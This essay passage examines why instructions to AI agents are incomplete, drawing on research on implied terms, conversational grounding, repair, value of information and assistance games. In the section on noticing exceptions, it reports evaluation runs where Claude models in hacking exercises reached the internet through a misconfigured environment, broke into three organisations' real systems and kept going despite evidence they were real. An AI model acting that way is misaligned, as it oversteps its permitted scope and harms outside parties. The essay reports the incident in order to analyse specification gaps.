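In all these arguments, the reader of the instructions knows very little. McCarthy's dunce doesn't know how puzzles work, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent knows nothing about people except what is on its list. Someone who wants to specify a task completely could reply that today's agents supply most of the unwritten conditions themselves.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) describe a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. If a vase later appears in its path, the robot will knock it over if it is rewarded only for moving boxes. A human worker with an equally short contract walks round the vase, because she knows that her employer could charge her for the damage or dismiss her, and she would feel bad about breaking it. Law and custom have added an implied term to her contract, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that robots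 would need to learn to fill in such terms too.

Language models have since learnt a lot about vases, boats and employers from human writing. You don't have to tell a current model that "cut the grass" means mowing. Most of the list can stay unwritten because the agent has already learnt it. This is a good answer to the everyday form of McCarthy's problem, and it largely deals with Searle's examples too.

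But an agent that has this knowledge may not use it. Any expert knows that a key-value store has to store data, and a language model can easily explain this, but the agent in that experiment still produced one that didn't. Krentsel and colleagues conclude that we can't assume agents will reliably apply such knowledge when the requirements omit it. A requirement gap can therefore persist even when the missing requirement is common sense.

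An agent also can't learn private facts from general knowledge. The vase may be cheap and about to be thrown away, or it may contain the ashes of the owner's father. By the reasoning behind Peng's theorem, an agent that has only the instruction and its training can't tell which. Giving it access to the owner's messages might help, but only if she has mentioned the vase in them.

New situations may have no established custom for an agent to learn. Someone drafting a park rule in 1958 knew about bicycles but not electric scooters or delivery robots. An agent can extend old customs to new cases and will often get them right. But several extensions may be equally reasonable, and the agent then has to guess which one the user would choose, if she has a view.

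Customs also differ between places and circumstances. In one of Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's variations, the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, so the worker should break the vase if she has to. In another, the injured people believe that breaking it will anger the gods and make recovery less likely. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that building a fixed set of norms into an agent is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. The agent has to work out which norms apply where it is.

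Relying on background knowledge makes the written specification shorter but harder to check. The user can't read the conditions that the agent will add, and a different model may add different ones.

### "Ask me about anything unexpected"

The user could instead end her list with a general instruction: "If anything unexpected happens, ask me first." This makes the specification complete in the sense that every situation is either on the list or covered by the last line.

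The agent still has to recognise when the last line applies. If "unexpected" means anything not on the list, the line applies constantly. The office manager didn't mention the colour of the delivery van or the name of the driver, and she doesn't want a message about either. She means anything unexpected that would matter to her. To tell what would matter, the agent needs much of the knowledge that the list was supposed to provide.

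Some narrow systems avoid this problem. Wu's sales system, for example, could decline a request that fitted none of its templates. It didn't have to assess the request's importance, because that kind of exception depends only on the request's form.

General agents have to notice exceptions for themselves. Krentsel and colleagues describe three evaluation runs in which Claude models took part in hacking exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but somebody had set up the environment wrongly. The models reached the internet and got into three organisations' real systems. They had evidence that these systems were real but carried on as if the systems were part of the exercise.

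Three runs out of the 141,006 reviewed doesn't tell us how often a model misses such a situation when it occurs, because most of the other runs probably didn't contain one. Nobody had told the models in these three runs to stop if the environment contradicted their instructions. Krentsel and colleagues recommend adding that requirement, which might have prompted the models to check but wouldn't have helped a model that had already explained the contradiction away.

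A default action has similar limits. "If in doubt, do nothing" is usually safe when the agent is shopping, because the user can buy the paper tomorrow, but it is less safe when the agent is managing the heating in a greenhouse during a frost. Even where stopping is harmless, an agent that misreads a situation may have no doubt and carry on without asking. An agent that doubts everything will ask too often, and each question takes up the user's time.

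Users can make the last line easier to apply by describing consequences rather than events, much as Maskin and Tirole's firms agree on values when they can't describe products. The office manager might write, "Ask me before you spend more than $100 or pay into an account we haven't used before." A program can check both conditions. If the fraudsters' website asks for payment into a new account, the agent will stop, even though nobody had thought of fraud. But neither condition would stop the agent after the flood, because it would be ordering the usual paper from the usual supplier at the usual price, for delivery to a flooded office.

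## How people reach mutual understanding in conversation

A human assistant asked to order the printer paper would probably hear about the flood and call the office manager before placing the order. People who work together rarely expect one message to settle everything. They ask questions and correct misunderstandings as they go. Psychologists and linguists have studied this process in detail, and some researchers argue from the results that an instruction written entirely in advance can't replace a conversation.

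### Presenting and accepting

Clark and Schaefer (1989) argued in *Contributing to Discourse* that saying the right words isn't enough to ask a question. They drew on a large collection of British conversations that researchers had secretly recorded. In one, a man asks how much time off Norman gets. The other man says "pardon", so the first man asks again, and the other replies, "oh, only Friday and Monday".

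Clark and Schaefer divide each contribution to a conversation into a presentation, in which the speaker offers some words, and an acceptance, in which the listener gives evidence of having understood them. The reply about Friday and Monday answers the question and shows that the other man understood it. If he had said "about six hundred pounds a month", the first man would have realised that the other man had misunderstood his question.

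*Common ground* is what the people in a conversation believe they all know or have agreed on. *Grounding* is the process by which they establish that the listener has understood something well enough for their present purpose. Listeners can give evidence of understanding, roughly from weakest to strongest, by continuing to pay attention, moving on to a relevant reply, saying "uh huh", putting what they heard in their own words, or repeating it word for word.

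If the listener says "uh huh", the speaker has to understand that too, and should presumably give evidence of having done so. Clark and Schaefer propose that this doesn't go on forever because each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the one before. In one recording, one person gives a book's number as "F six two" and the other repeats it. The first person says "yes", and the other says "thanks very much". The exchange stops there because moving on with the conversation is enough evidence.

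### Well enough for the purpose

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, accept that understanding is never perfect. Under their *grounding criterion*, people aim for both parties to believe that the listener has understood the speaker "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Someone who rings directory enquiries needs every digit of a telephone number, and in one British study callers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. Someone listening to gossip can just nod. The parties may also set different standards. For example, a father may keep checking that his five-year-old can work a machine long after the child thinks he has understood.

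A complete specification has to meet a much higher standard than a conversation does, because it must settle every choice the agent could face. Two friends can agree well enough on which concert tickets to buy without mentioning loudspeaker towers, and if a tower turns out to block the best seats, they can talk again.

Speakers and listeners also try to minimize their combined effort, which Clark and Brennan call the principle of *least collaborative effort*. This explains why speakers say things they know may be inadequate. In one experiment, a speaker who had to identify an abstract shape called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?" in a rising tone that invited the listener to object. A flawless description would have taken longer to work out, and might have been impossible because the speaker didn't know how the shape looked to the listener.

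The easiest way to reach an understanding depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan discuss a study in which tutors told students how to assemble a pump. Over the telephone, the tutors first got the student to find a part, and only then said what to do with it. When they typed, they put both steps in one message. Clark and Brennan argue that producing words and taking turns both take more effort on a keyboard than over the telephone, so it makes sense to do more in each turn. In letters and email, where a reader's question may take days to arrive, it usually takes less effort to revise a message before sending it than to rely on the reader to ask.

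So under this theory, conversation isn't always the best approach. Someone chatting with an agent that replies in seconds can start with a few words and make corrections as they go. Someone who leaves an agent to work overnight is more like a person writing a letter and, by the same reasoning, should give fuller instructions at the start.

### Learning to say "the ice skater"

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied how strangers build common ground as they describe odd shapes to each other. Eight pairs of students took part, with a screen between the partners. Both partners had the same 12 tangram figures, which are shapes made from seven simple pieces, many of which look vaguely like people. One student, the director, had the figures in a set order, and the other, the matcher, had to put an identical set in the same order. They could talk as much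 as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

Directors used an average of 41 words per figure over 3.7 turns in the first round, and 8 words over about one turn in the last. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the end called it "the ice skater". Matchers asked for more detail on 36% of the figures in the first round but only 3% in the last. For example, when one director called a figure the rabbit and the matcher hesitated, the director added that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down. The pairs put only 2% of the figures in the wrong place.

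Practice at describing shapes probably explains part of the improvement. But in earlier experiments by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, speakers shortened their descriptions over time only if the listener could reply, so practice can't explain all of it.

By the sixth round, that matcher knew which card to pick up from "the ice skater" alone, although the phrase contained far less information than the description in the first round. Searle's orders to cut the grass and cut the cake suggested that an instruction can be complete for one reader and not for another. The tangram experiment shows how someone comes to need only a short instruction. An agent that remembers earlier tasks could perhaps learn this the same way, while one that starts afresh each time would need the long description again.

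In *Understanding by Addressees and Overhearers* (1989), Michael Schober and Herbert Clark tested whether someone who only hears a conversation can understand it as well as someone who takes part. Overhearers listened to a director and a matcher arranging tangram figures and tried to arrange the same figures themselves. Those who listened from the beginning heard every word but couldn't respond, and they made more mistakes than the matchers did. Those who started listening late did even worse, having missed the rounds in which the pair settled on names for the figures.

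More surprisingly, the overhearers who heard everything still did worse than the matchers, probably because the director moved on once the matcher was satisfied. An overhearer who was puzzled by something else had no way to say so.

An agent that reads an instruction written for it is better off than an overhearer, because the user chose the words with the agent in mind. But people also forward emails and meeting notes to agents and ask them to do what was agreed. The agent is then an overhearer, and the people whose words it reads may have settled months ago on their own shorthand, like "the ice skater".

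### Lego models from live and recorded instructions

*Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004) describes the experiment closest to giving an agent all its instructions in advance. The speakers, called directors, knew that their listeners couldn't reply. Each director had a finished model made of six to eight large Lego blocks, and a builder who couldn't see the model had to make an identical one from loose blocks.

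In twenty-eight pairs of students, a director gave a builder live instructions for making models from blocks. In half of these pairs, the director could see the builder's blocks, while in the others a low barrier hid them. In ten more pairs, the director recorded instructions for a builder who used them about a week later and could pause and rewind the tape as often as necessary. Every pair made ten models.

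| | Live, blocks visible | Live, blocks hidden | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with a mistake | 4% | 5% | 39% |
| Blocks wrong | 0.6% | 0.8% | 12.5% |
| Average time per model | 90 seconds | 194 seconds | 274 seconds to record, 245 to build |

Recording saved no time overall. The director and builder spent a combined 519 seconds on each model, while a live pair with the blocks hidden spent under 400.

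The directors had the finished model in front of them, so they knew exactly what they wanted, and nothing unforeseen happened to the blocks. Every mistake came from a detail that the director didn't convey properly or the builder misread. Even with a fully settled intent about eight blocks, the pairs failed to communicate it in well over a third of the attempts.

The instructions seem to have caused most of the errors. The builder with the worst recording got all ten models wrong. Clark and Krych gave the same recording to a second builder, who got nine wrong.

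But 61% of the models built from recordings were right, so advance instructions can work. The best recorded pair did about as well as the worst live pair. Better instructions are also easy to imagine. Lego puts printed ones in its boxes, and a list of each block's colour, size and position on a grid would have left the builder nothing to guess. The students recording instructions spoke spontaneously, had no training in giving instructions and never learnt how their earlier models had turned out, whereas the live pairs saw any mistakes after each model. Clark and Krych point out that readers seem to understand journalists and novelists, who get no immediate feedback, and credit this to the writers' training and experience in writing and revising.

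In the live condition where directors could see the blocks, pairs made about as many mistakes as in the one where they couldn't, but they took less than half the time and used less than half the words (213 per model compared with 450). Builders would hold a block just above the spot where they thought it went and wait. The director would then say "okay", shake their head or go on to the next block. Pairs spent 5% of their time checking blocks, compared with 21% when the director couldn't see them. Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference, which suggests that seeing the work was what helped.

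### Repair, and mistakes that nobody notices

*Repair* means detecting and correcting a misunderstanding during a conversation. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) measured how often listeners ask for it. They recorded families and friends talking informally in 12 languages, including Mandarin, Italian, Siwu (from Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, listeners asked for repair 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes.

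Speakers of all 12 languages used the same three kinds of signal. They asked an open question ("Huh?"), asked about one part of what they had heard ("Who?") or offered a guess for the other person to confirm ("She had a boy?"). "Huh?" takes the listener the least effort, but it usually makes the speaker repeat everything. People tended to use the most specific signal they could, so the speaker often only had to say "yeah". On average, the question and the reply together were no longer than the sentence they repaired.

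These figures don't measure how often people misunderstand instructions. Many of the problems were with hearing. When there was noise, the estimated chance that the listener would use an open signal rose from 39% to 78%. Written instructions avoid this kind of problem. But the count includes only problems that listeners noticed, so it leaves out cases where a listener misunderstood but was confident they had understood.

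*Repair After Next Turn* (1992), by the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff, examines how speakers catch these unnoticed misunderstandings. The listener misinterprets what the speaker said and replies accordingly, and the speaker notices the misunderstanding from the reply and corrects it. Schegloff called this *third-position repair* because the correction comes third, after the original words and the reply.

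Clark and Schaefer give an example from a real conversation. One person asks who evaluates the property, and the other says it is whoever you ask, the surveyor for the building society. The questioner replies, "no, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market", and the other person answers, "whatever people will pay". Neither could have corrected the mistake earlier, because the questioner thought the question was clear and the other person thought they had understood it.

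In a conversation, people can correct this kind of mistake in a sentence or two. When someone gives an order to an agent, though, the agent's first response may be to act. If the agent takes "get the property evaluated" to mean hiring a surveyor, the owner may not discover the misunderstanding until the surveyor sends an invoice.

### The argument from grounding

These findings suggest an argument against relying on a mandate given in advance:

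1. To know that the agent has understood her, the user needs evidence of what it took her to mean. Linguists call this evidence *uptake*.
2. Uptake shows only in a response.
3. If the user signs a mandate and hears nothing until the agent has acted, she gets no response beforehand.
4. So she can't know before the agent acts that it has understood her.

The argument adds to the difficulty of knowing that a specification is complete, but it doesn't show that a complete one can't exist. The user can't be sure that she has left nothing out, or that the agent interprets her instructions as she meant them. Her mandate might still settle every choice, and the agent might interpret it perfectly, without her having any evidence of either.

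The third premise describes only one way of using a mandate. The agent could also restate the mandate and wait for the user to agree, as Wu's sales system did with every question, and the designers of payment mandates could require this step. The user would then have evidence that the agent had understood the mandate before it made any payment.

The strength of that evidence depends on the form of the restatement. Clark and Schaefer rank word-for-word repetition as the strongest evidence, and this holds for a telephone number, where only the digits matter. But an agent that repeats "as close to the main stage as possible" has shown only that it received the text. A paraphrase is more useful. If the agent says it will take the nearest seats even if something blocks the view, the user can object at once. But she gets that chance only if the agent mentions the view. A restatement that covers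 every possible case would be as hard to write as a complete mandate, and the user would have to read it.

The first two premises also need qualifying, because the evidence doesn't have to come from this reader on this occasion. Suppose a furniture company watches 20 people assemble a bookcase and rewrites the steps that confused them before printing the manual. The next customer gets every instruction in advance and can't ask the company anything, but the company has good reason to expect the bookcase to stand up because it has already seen how other people responded to the instructions. Similarly, a user can have the agent practise on last month's orders, or rely on the fifty times it has already bought the right paper. This works as long as the new task is like the old ones, so it doesn't help when something different happens, such as a flood.

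Conversation doesn't produce a complete specification either, and nobody who studies grounding claims that it does. Two people who are talking can leave a matter open because they expect to be able to settle it later if it comes up, but someone who signs a mandate and then becomes unreachable has to settle it now or leave it to the agent.

The experiments therefore show that instructing someone in advance takes more effort and fails more often, at least when untrained people do it, but not that it is impossible. Better drafting, diagrams or a trial run could have prevented the kind of extra mistakes people made in Clark and Krych's Lego study. The stronger case against advance specification still rests on wants that the user hasn't formed and events that nobody has foreseen, and the study included neither.

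### Two generals and a messenger

*Common knowledge* is a more demanding standard of mutual understanding than the grounding criterion. A fact is common knowledge between two parties if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990) that parties can't create common knowledge by exchanging messages that might get lost.

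They explain it with an old puzzle. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy army. They will win if they attack together, but whoever attacks alone will lose. The first general sends a messenger to say "attack at dawn", knowing that the enemy may capture the messenger. If the messenger gets through, the second general knows the plan, but the first doesn't know that the message arrived. The second can send the messenger back with a confirmation, but then he won't know whether it arrived. Each further confirmation leaves its sender with the same doubt.

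No number of confirmations is enough. Suppose the generals have a procedure that guarantees neither ever attacks alone, and take the case in which they attack after the fewest messages have arrived. The sender of the last of these messages can't tell whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it hadn't. The other general would then have to attack too, because the procedure never lets either attack alone. They would therefore attack after one fewer message, which contradicts the assumption that this was the fewest. The fewest must then be zero, so generals who won't attack without having agreed on anything can never attack.

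People get around this by accepting less than certainty. In Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Don and Michael arrange by email to meet at a restaurant. If the connection is unreliable, they may exchange a few more messages before they treat the plan as agreed, and Don may telephone if he hears nothing. They will probably still meet for dinner, even though they never achieve common knowledge in Halpern and Moses's sense.

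The theorem is a weak argument against advance instructions, because it applies just as much to conversation over an unreliable link as to a signed mandate. It also concerns whether a message has arrived, not what the message leaves out. The generals could have a detailed plan of attack and still be unable to make it common knowledge, while two people in the same room can easily do so with a vague plan.

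A user who wants her agent to buy tickets usually doesn't need common knowledge. If the mandate arrives, the agent can act on it whether or not she knows it did. She does have a problem if her actions depend on the agent's, for example if she plans to buy the tickets herself unless the agent already has them. Without a reliable confirmation, they could both buy the tickets, or neither could end up buying them.

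### From people to AI agents

İnan, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Dialogue is the Plan*, apply the research on grounding to AI agents. In their opening example, two agents are arranging a meeting. One writes "Schedule it for 2 PM" and the other replies "Confirmed". Both wrongly assume they are in the same time zone, so the exchange looks successful but the meeting will fail.

İnan and colleagues think such failures are partly due to how designers treat language. Many agents plan privately and use language only to take orders and report results. The researchers propose making conversation part of the planning instead. Asking for clarification would be one of the actions an agent could choose, and it would ask when its uncertainty about what somebody wants passed a threshold. It would record what the parties have agreed separately from what it has only inferred. Testers would check whether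 the agent verified its interpretation before acting, as well as whether it finished the task.

İnan and colleagues also consider ambiguity useful. Following the principle of least collaborative effort, they argue that vagueness saves work when the parties share enough common ground and can easily correct mistakes. Between two colleagues in the same office, "2 PM" is a better message than one that spells out the time zone. They criticise designers who try to write every assumption into the messages agents exchange, because this takes a lot of work and the results still fail when something unexpected happens.

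This is nearly the opposite of Peng's view, in which any private detail missing from a prompt is a loss. Which view is right for a particular detail depends largely on how hard a mistake would be to correct. Moving a meeting takes an apology and a new invitation, so it makes sense to be brief, but brevity is risky when the agent is buying nonrefundable tickets.

The time zone example supports the proposals less well than it first seems to. One extra field for the time zone, which calendar software commonly stores with each appointment, would have prevented the mistake. The proposed threshold might not have helped, because both agents assumed they shared a time zone and so had no uncertainty to prompt a question. A routine restatement in the agent's own words, which conveys more than an "uh huh", would have worked better. If the second agent had replied "Confirmed, 2 PM in New York", the first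 could have spotted the problem even though neither had any doubts.

İnan and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual. They cite experiments on AI systems but report none of their own, and they assume that everyone involved cooperates in good faith. The theory they build on comes from studies of people, and some steps in the argument may not carry over to agents.

The evidence that listeners do worse when they can't respond comes from experiments in which students worked with tangram figures and Lego blocks. A language model might follow a long instruction more carefully than a student listening to a recording, or it might misread the instruction in ways no student would. Finding out would require experiments with models.

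The principle of least collaborative effort also assumes that both parties' time matters. But an agent can read a ten-page document in seconds, and most users care little about how hard it works, so saving the user effort matters more. Sometimes a long specification she can reuse will do that, and sometimes a question she can answer with "yes" will.

The weaker signs of understanding may mean less when they come from an agent. A person who keeps listening and replies sensibly has usually understood. A language model can produce a fluent, relevant reply to almost anything, so a user who takes "Confirmed" as proof of understanding may be relying on a habit that works only with people. Studies of human conversation don't establish how reliable that reply is when it comes from an agent.

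Third-position repair depends much less on human psychology. If neither side has noticed a misunderstanding, they can discover it only when one of them acts on it. The same is true when one side is an agent, but the agent can start with a reversible step. It can fill the shopping basket and stop before paying, as the builders in Clark and Krych's study held a block over the model and waited for the director to react.

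## When a question is worth its cost

If an agent fills a shopping basket and stops before paying, the user still has to approve or reject the purchase. She could have avoided this by supplying the same information in a fuller order, but writing down each extra detail takes effort, even if the situation it covers never arises. The agent can instead ask only when the situation does arise, but the question interrupts her, and an item may sell out while the agent waits. For each open detail, we can therefore work out what the answer is worth and whether specifying it in advance or answering a question later would burden her less.

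### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is the expected improvement in the outcome from learning an answer before acting. Decision theorists developed the idea in the 1960s, and researchers now apply it to AI assistants. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question in a way that we can write as

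V = E[max E(U(y) | o)] − max E(U(y))

Here y is an action the agent could take, U(y) is its value to the user, and o is her answer to the question. E is an average over the possibilities, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are, and "max" means the agent picks the best y. The first term is the value the agent can expect if it hears the answer and then acts, and the last is the value it can expect if it acts now.

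Suppose the agent has found one pair of central seats and one pair of side seats at the same price. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants the central pair and a 40% chance that she wants the side pair. The right pair is worth 100 to her and the wrong pair 20. If the agent buys the central seats without asking, the expected result is

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68.

The side seats would give 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52, so the central pair, at 68, is the better guess. If the agent asks first, it buys the right pair whatever she answers, which is worth 100. The answer is worth 100 − 68 = 32, so asking is worthwhile if it costs less than that.

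Delay can also reduce the value of asking. If there is a 40% chance that both pairs will sell while the agent waits, and having no tickets is worth nothing, the expected value of asking is 0.6 × 100 = 60. The agent should then buy the central seats at once, although they may well be the wrong choice.

If one option is right and the other is wrong, the value of asking is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong times the loss from a wrong guess. Here is how the example changes when we alter one thing at a time.

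| Situation | Acting at once gives | Asking is worth |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 68 | 0.4 × 80 = 32 |
| The agent is 95% sure she wants the centre | 96 | 0.05 × 80 = 4 |
| A cheap local gig, with everything worth a tenth as much | 6.8 | 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 |
| The seller exchanges wrong tickets, leaving her with 90 | 96 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

In the last row, the agent is as unsure as it was at the start, but a mistake costs so little that the agent should usually buy without asking. Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to ask. For example, when a detail is underconstrained, the answer is worth nothing, however unsure the agent is.

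Many systems choose questions without considering how much the answers matter. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) criticises the common approach of asking whatever reduces uncertainty most until the agent is sure enough. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably worth more, even if the assistant is equally unsure about both.

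*Value of Information* (2026) describes a framework for communication between people and agents in which the agent subtracts a fixed cost from the value of each possible question and asks the one with the highest result. When no question is worth more than it costs, the agent acts.

### Doing nothing, asking or acting

Pranav M R and colleagues connect their approach to two of the twelve design principles in Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's second principle is to allow for uncertainty about the user's goals. The fifth is to ask the user about important uncertainties, while taking into account the downside of bothering them needlessly.

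Horvitz applied these to LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to put an appointment in her calendar. It could do nothing, ask her or go ahead. The best choice depends on how good each outcome would be. Suppose the outcomes have these values on a scale from 0 to 100:

| | She wants an appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | 0 |
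| Ask | 90 | 80 |
| Do nothing | 40 | 100 |

If p is the probability that she wants an appointment, doing nothing has an expected value of 100 − 60p, asking has 80 + 10p and going ahead has 100p. Doing nothing is best when p is below 29%, asking is best between 29% and 89%, and going ahead is best above 89%. If she is concentrating on something else, the value of an unwanted question might fall from 80 to 60. LookOut should then ask only when p is between 44% and 86%.

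Horvitz directly assigned a value to asking, whereas the newer formula calculates that value from what the agent would do after each answer. His program, LookOut, could also sometimes avoid choosing between asking and guessing by doing only the part of a task that was clear. If someone emailed to suggest meeting "sometime next week", LookOut opened the calendar at that week and left the user to pick the hour.

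### Letting the user correct a mistake

In the version of the ticket example with exchanges, the agent learns what the user wants by buying the wrong seats and being corrected. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues account for this kind of learning in REVOIR, a method for language-model agents. A model lists several things the user might want and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. It then simulates her answers to possible questions and, if she can respond afterwards, her corrections to possible actions. REVOIR asks a question only if asking is still better than acting after costs are subtracted.

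When users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often found no benefit in asking first. Earlier methods mostly treated the assistant's action as the end of the conversation, so they couldn't account for corrections.

Corrections help only if the user notices the mistake in time. The 90 in the ticket example holds only if she looks at her tickets before the seller stops accepting exchanges, rather than discovering the pillar on the night of the concert. If there is only a 50% chance of that, a wrong purchase leaves her with an average of 55, and asking first is worth 0.4 × 45 = 18.

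### What to settle beforehand

Whether to write a detail down or wait for a question depends on how often the detail will come up. Suppose adding "centre, not side" to her order takes the user 2 units of effort, and answering a question about it takes 5. If there is a 30% chance that the choice will arise, waiting for the question takes 1.5 units on average, so she should leave the line out. But if she sends the agent to twenty sales a year under the same standing order, answering the questions takes an average of 30 units a year, while writing the line still takes 2.

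Lawmakers face a similar choice. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares rules, whose content is fixed before people act, with standards, whose content a court fixes afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. A rule takes more work to create, because somebody has to determine the right limit first. With a standard, more of the work comes later, when drivers have to guess what a court would find reasonable and courts have to decide. Rules therefore tend to be better for situations that recur often, since one decision covers many cases. For rare situations, it usually takes less work to decide only if one arises.

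Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires. The same should hold for an agent, which would be more likely to comply with "at most $1,000" than with "a reasonable price".

Kaplow emphasises that how early you settle something is separate from how much detail you go into. The rule "Never a side seat" settles a question in advance in four words, while a standard can be complicated if a court has to weigh a dozen factors before deciding whether someone drove unreasonably. So a user who wants to settle things early doesn't always need a long document, although a rule as short as this one will sometimes exclude a side seat she would have loved.

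A standard differs from a clarification in when the case is decided. Under a standard, the driver acts first and learns later whether the court approves, much as an agent might buy the tickets and hear the user's complaint afterwards. When an agent asks for clarification, the user decides the case before the agent acts. This avoids the driver's risk, but it only works if the user is there to answer.

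### Eight bits or four

A question can spare the user from writing about things that never happen, and it can also make the answer much shorter. Orlitsky (1990), in *Worst-case interactive communication. I. Two messages are almost optimal*, studied cases where one person has to learn something another knows, and how much less they need to communicate if both can talk. His best-known example is the league problem, which Rajsbaum (2021) explains step by step in *Alice and Bob Communication Complexity and Privacy under dependent inputs*.

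A sports league has 256 teams. Alice knows only which team won a match, and Bob knows only which two teams played. They want Bob to learn the winner with no chance of error.

If only Alice can send a message, she needs a different one for every team. If two teams shared a message, they might be the two that played, and Bob couldn't tell which had won. With 256 teams, she needs 8 bits, because 2⁸ = 256.

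If Bob can speak first, they need only 4 bits:

1. Before the match, they give every team a different 8-bit number.
2. Bob compares the numbers of the two teams that played and finds the first position where they differ. For 10010100 and 10110101, it is the third.
3. He sends Alice that position. There are eight positions, so this takes 3 bits.
4. Alice replies with the winner's digit in that position, which takes 1 bit. A 1 means that the second team won.

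Asking saves more bits in a larger league. With 65,536 teams, Alice needs 16 bits by herself, but she and Bob need only 5 between them if he can ask.

Alice's 8-bit message gives the team's full number, so it answers all eight questions Bob could have asked. When he can tell her which question matters, she answers only that one. A user who writes an order in advance is in Alice's position. She knows what she likes but not which seats the agent will have to choose between, so she has to cover every comparison that could come up. An agent that has found two pairs of seats can ask her about the one difference between them.

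Both methods always give Bob the right answer, so the league problem doesn't show that advance specification is impossible. It shows that the methods differ in how many bits they need. Orlitsky proved that in this setting a single message can replace any conversation. Alice can go through every conversation the two might have had and mark which ones fit what she knows, and Bob can find the winner from her list. The list can be exponentially longer than the conversation, but never more than that. The proof also limits how many bits a conversation can save, so for 256 teams no exchange can always succeed with fewer than 4 bits, however many messages it uses.

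Conversation has less of an advantage in other problems. In what Orlitsky calls balanced problems, where each person is about as uncertain as the other, a single message never needs more than about twice the minimum number of bits. A shared way of referring to the options can also make the question unnecessary. In *Energy Conscious Interactive Communication for Sensor Networks*, Agnihotri and Nuggehalli point out that if the radio had announced that "the first team" or "the second team" had won, Alice could have passed that on in one bit. Similarly, a user who has the same shortlist of seats as her agent can write "the second".

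Bits are also a poor measure of a person's effort. Reading 8 bits in one message may be far less trouble than exchanging 4 bits over two days, as the principle of least collaborative effort would suggest. But Orlitsky's result offers some encouragement to designers of agents because, in his model at least, a good question saves most of the bits that a long conversation could. He showed that one question and one answer always come fairly close to the minimum number of bits, using at most four times that number plus three.

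### Agents that start out unsure of the goal

An agent asks only if it is unsure what the user wants, but many AI systems are given a fixed objective and treat it as correct. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes making the uncertainty part of the agent's task. It describes a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an *assistance game*. Both receive the same reward, which measures how well things go for the person. The person knows from the start what the reward depends on, while the robot has only a list of possibilities and a probability for each. Both take actions, watch each other and try to get the highest total reward.

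The robot gains only when the person does. This gives the robot a reason to find out what she wants and gives her a reason to teach it, without anyone having to specify either behavior.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person and a robot making office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

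Suppose θ is 0.51, so she very slightly prefers paperclips. If she thought only about her own turn, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would probably conclude that she much prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she has almost no preference and make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's.

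A robot that assumed people always do what is best for them at that moment would misread her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this assumption can lead to worse results, and advise designers to expect users to act in ways that convey information.

The game suits underexpressed details, where the person has an answer and the robot has to discover it, but not indeterminate ones, because it assumes that she knows θ before the game starts and that θ never changes. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later relied on the human's full information to make the game exponentially easier to solve.

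The designer also has to list everything the user might want, which could be harder than specifying what she does want. The robot in the example can learn anything about her taste for paperclips and staples, but if she wants rubber bands and they aren't on the list, it will never find out.

*Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for such a list. In its version, the person can have any number of goals, and these can change during the conversation. For example, "buy cake ingredients" might become "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12", and asking about other requirements might reveal another goal, "don't buy dairy".

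Their method, GOOD, uses a language model to track these goals. After each round of conversation, the model proposes new sets of goals and removes ones that the user has met or that now seem unlikely. In the more careful of two versions, it then compares the sets in pairs and judges which better fits what the user said. GOOD uses these wins and losses to estimate each set's win rate, and acts on a set only when that rate is above 85% and the estimate is fairly certain. It can also keep talking to the user.

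Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping and on household tasks for a simulated robot. They compared it with an agent that saw the whole conversation but kept no list of goals. Human raters scored the groceries at 75% on average with GOOD and 65% without it, and the household tasks at 63% and 44%. GOOD took longer, at 5.6 minutes instead of 3.9 for the groceries and 13.9 instead of 4.1 for the robot. A simpler version, which asked the model which goals were most likely, did about as well with the human raters. But when a reasoning model ran that version on the groceries, a model judge scored it no higher than the agent without a list, and it took 43 minutes instead of under four.

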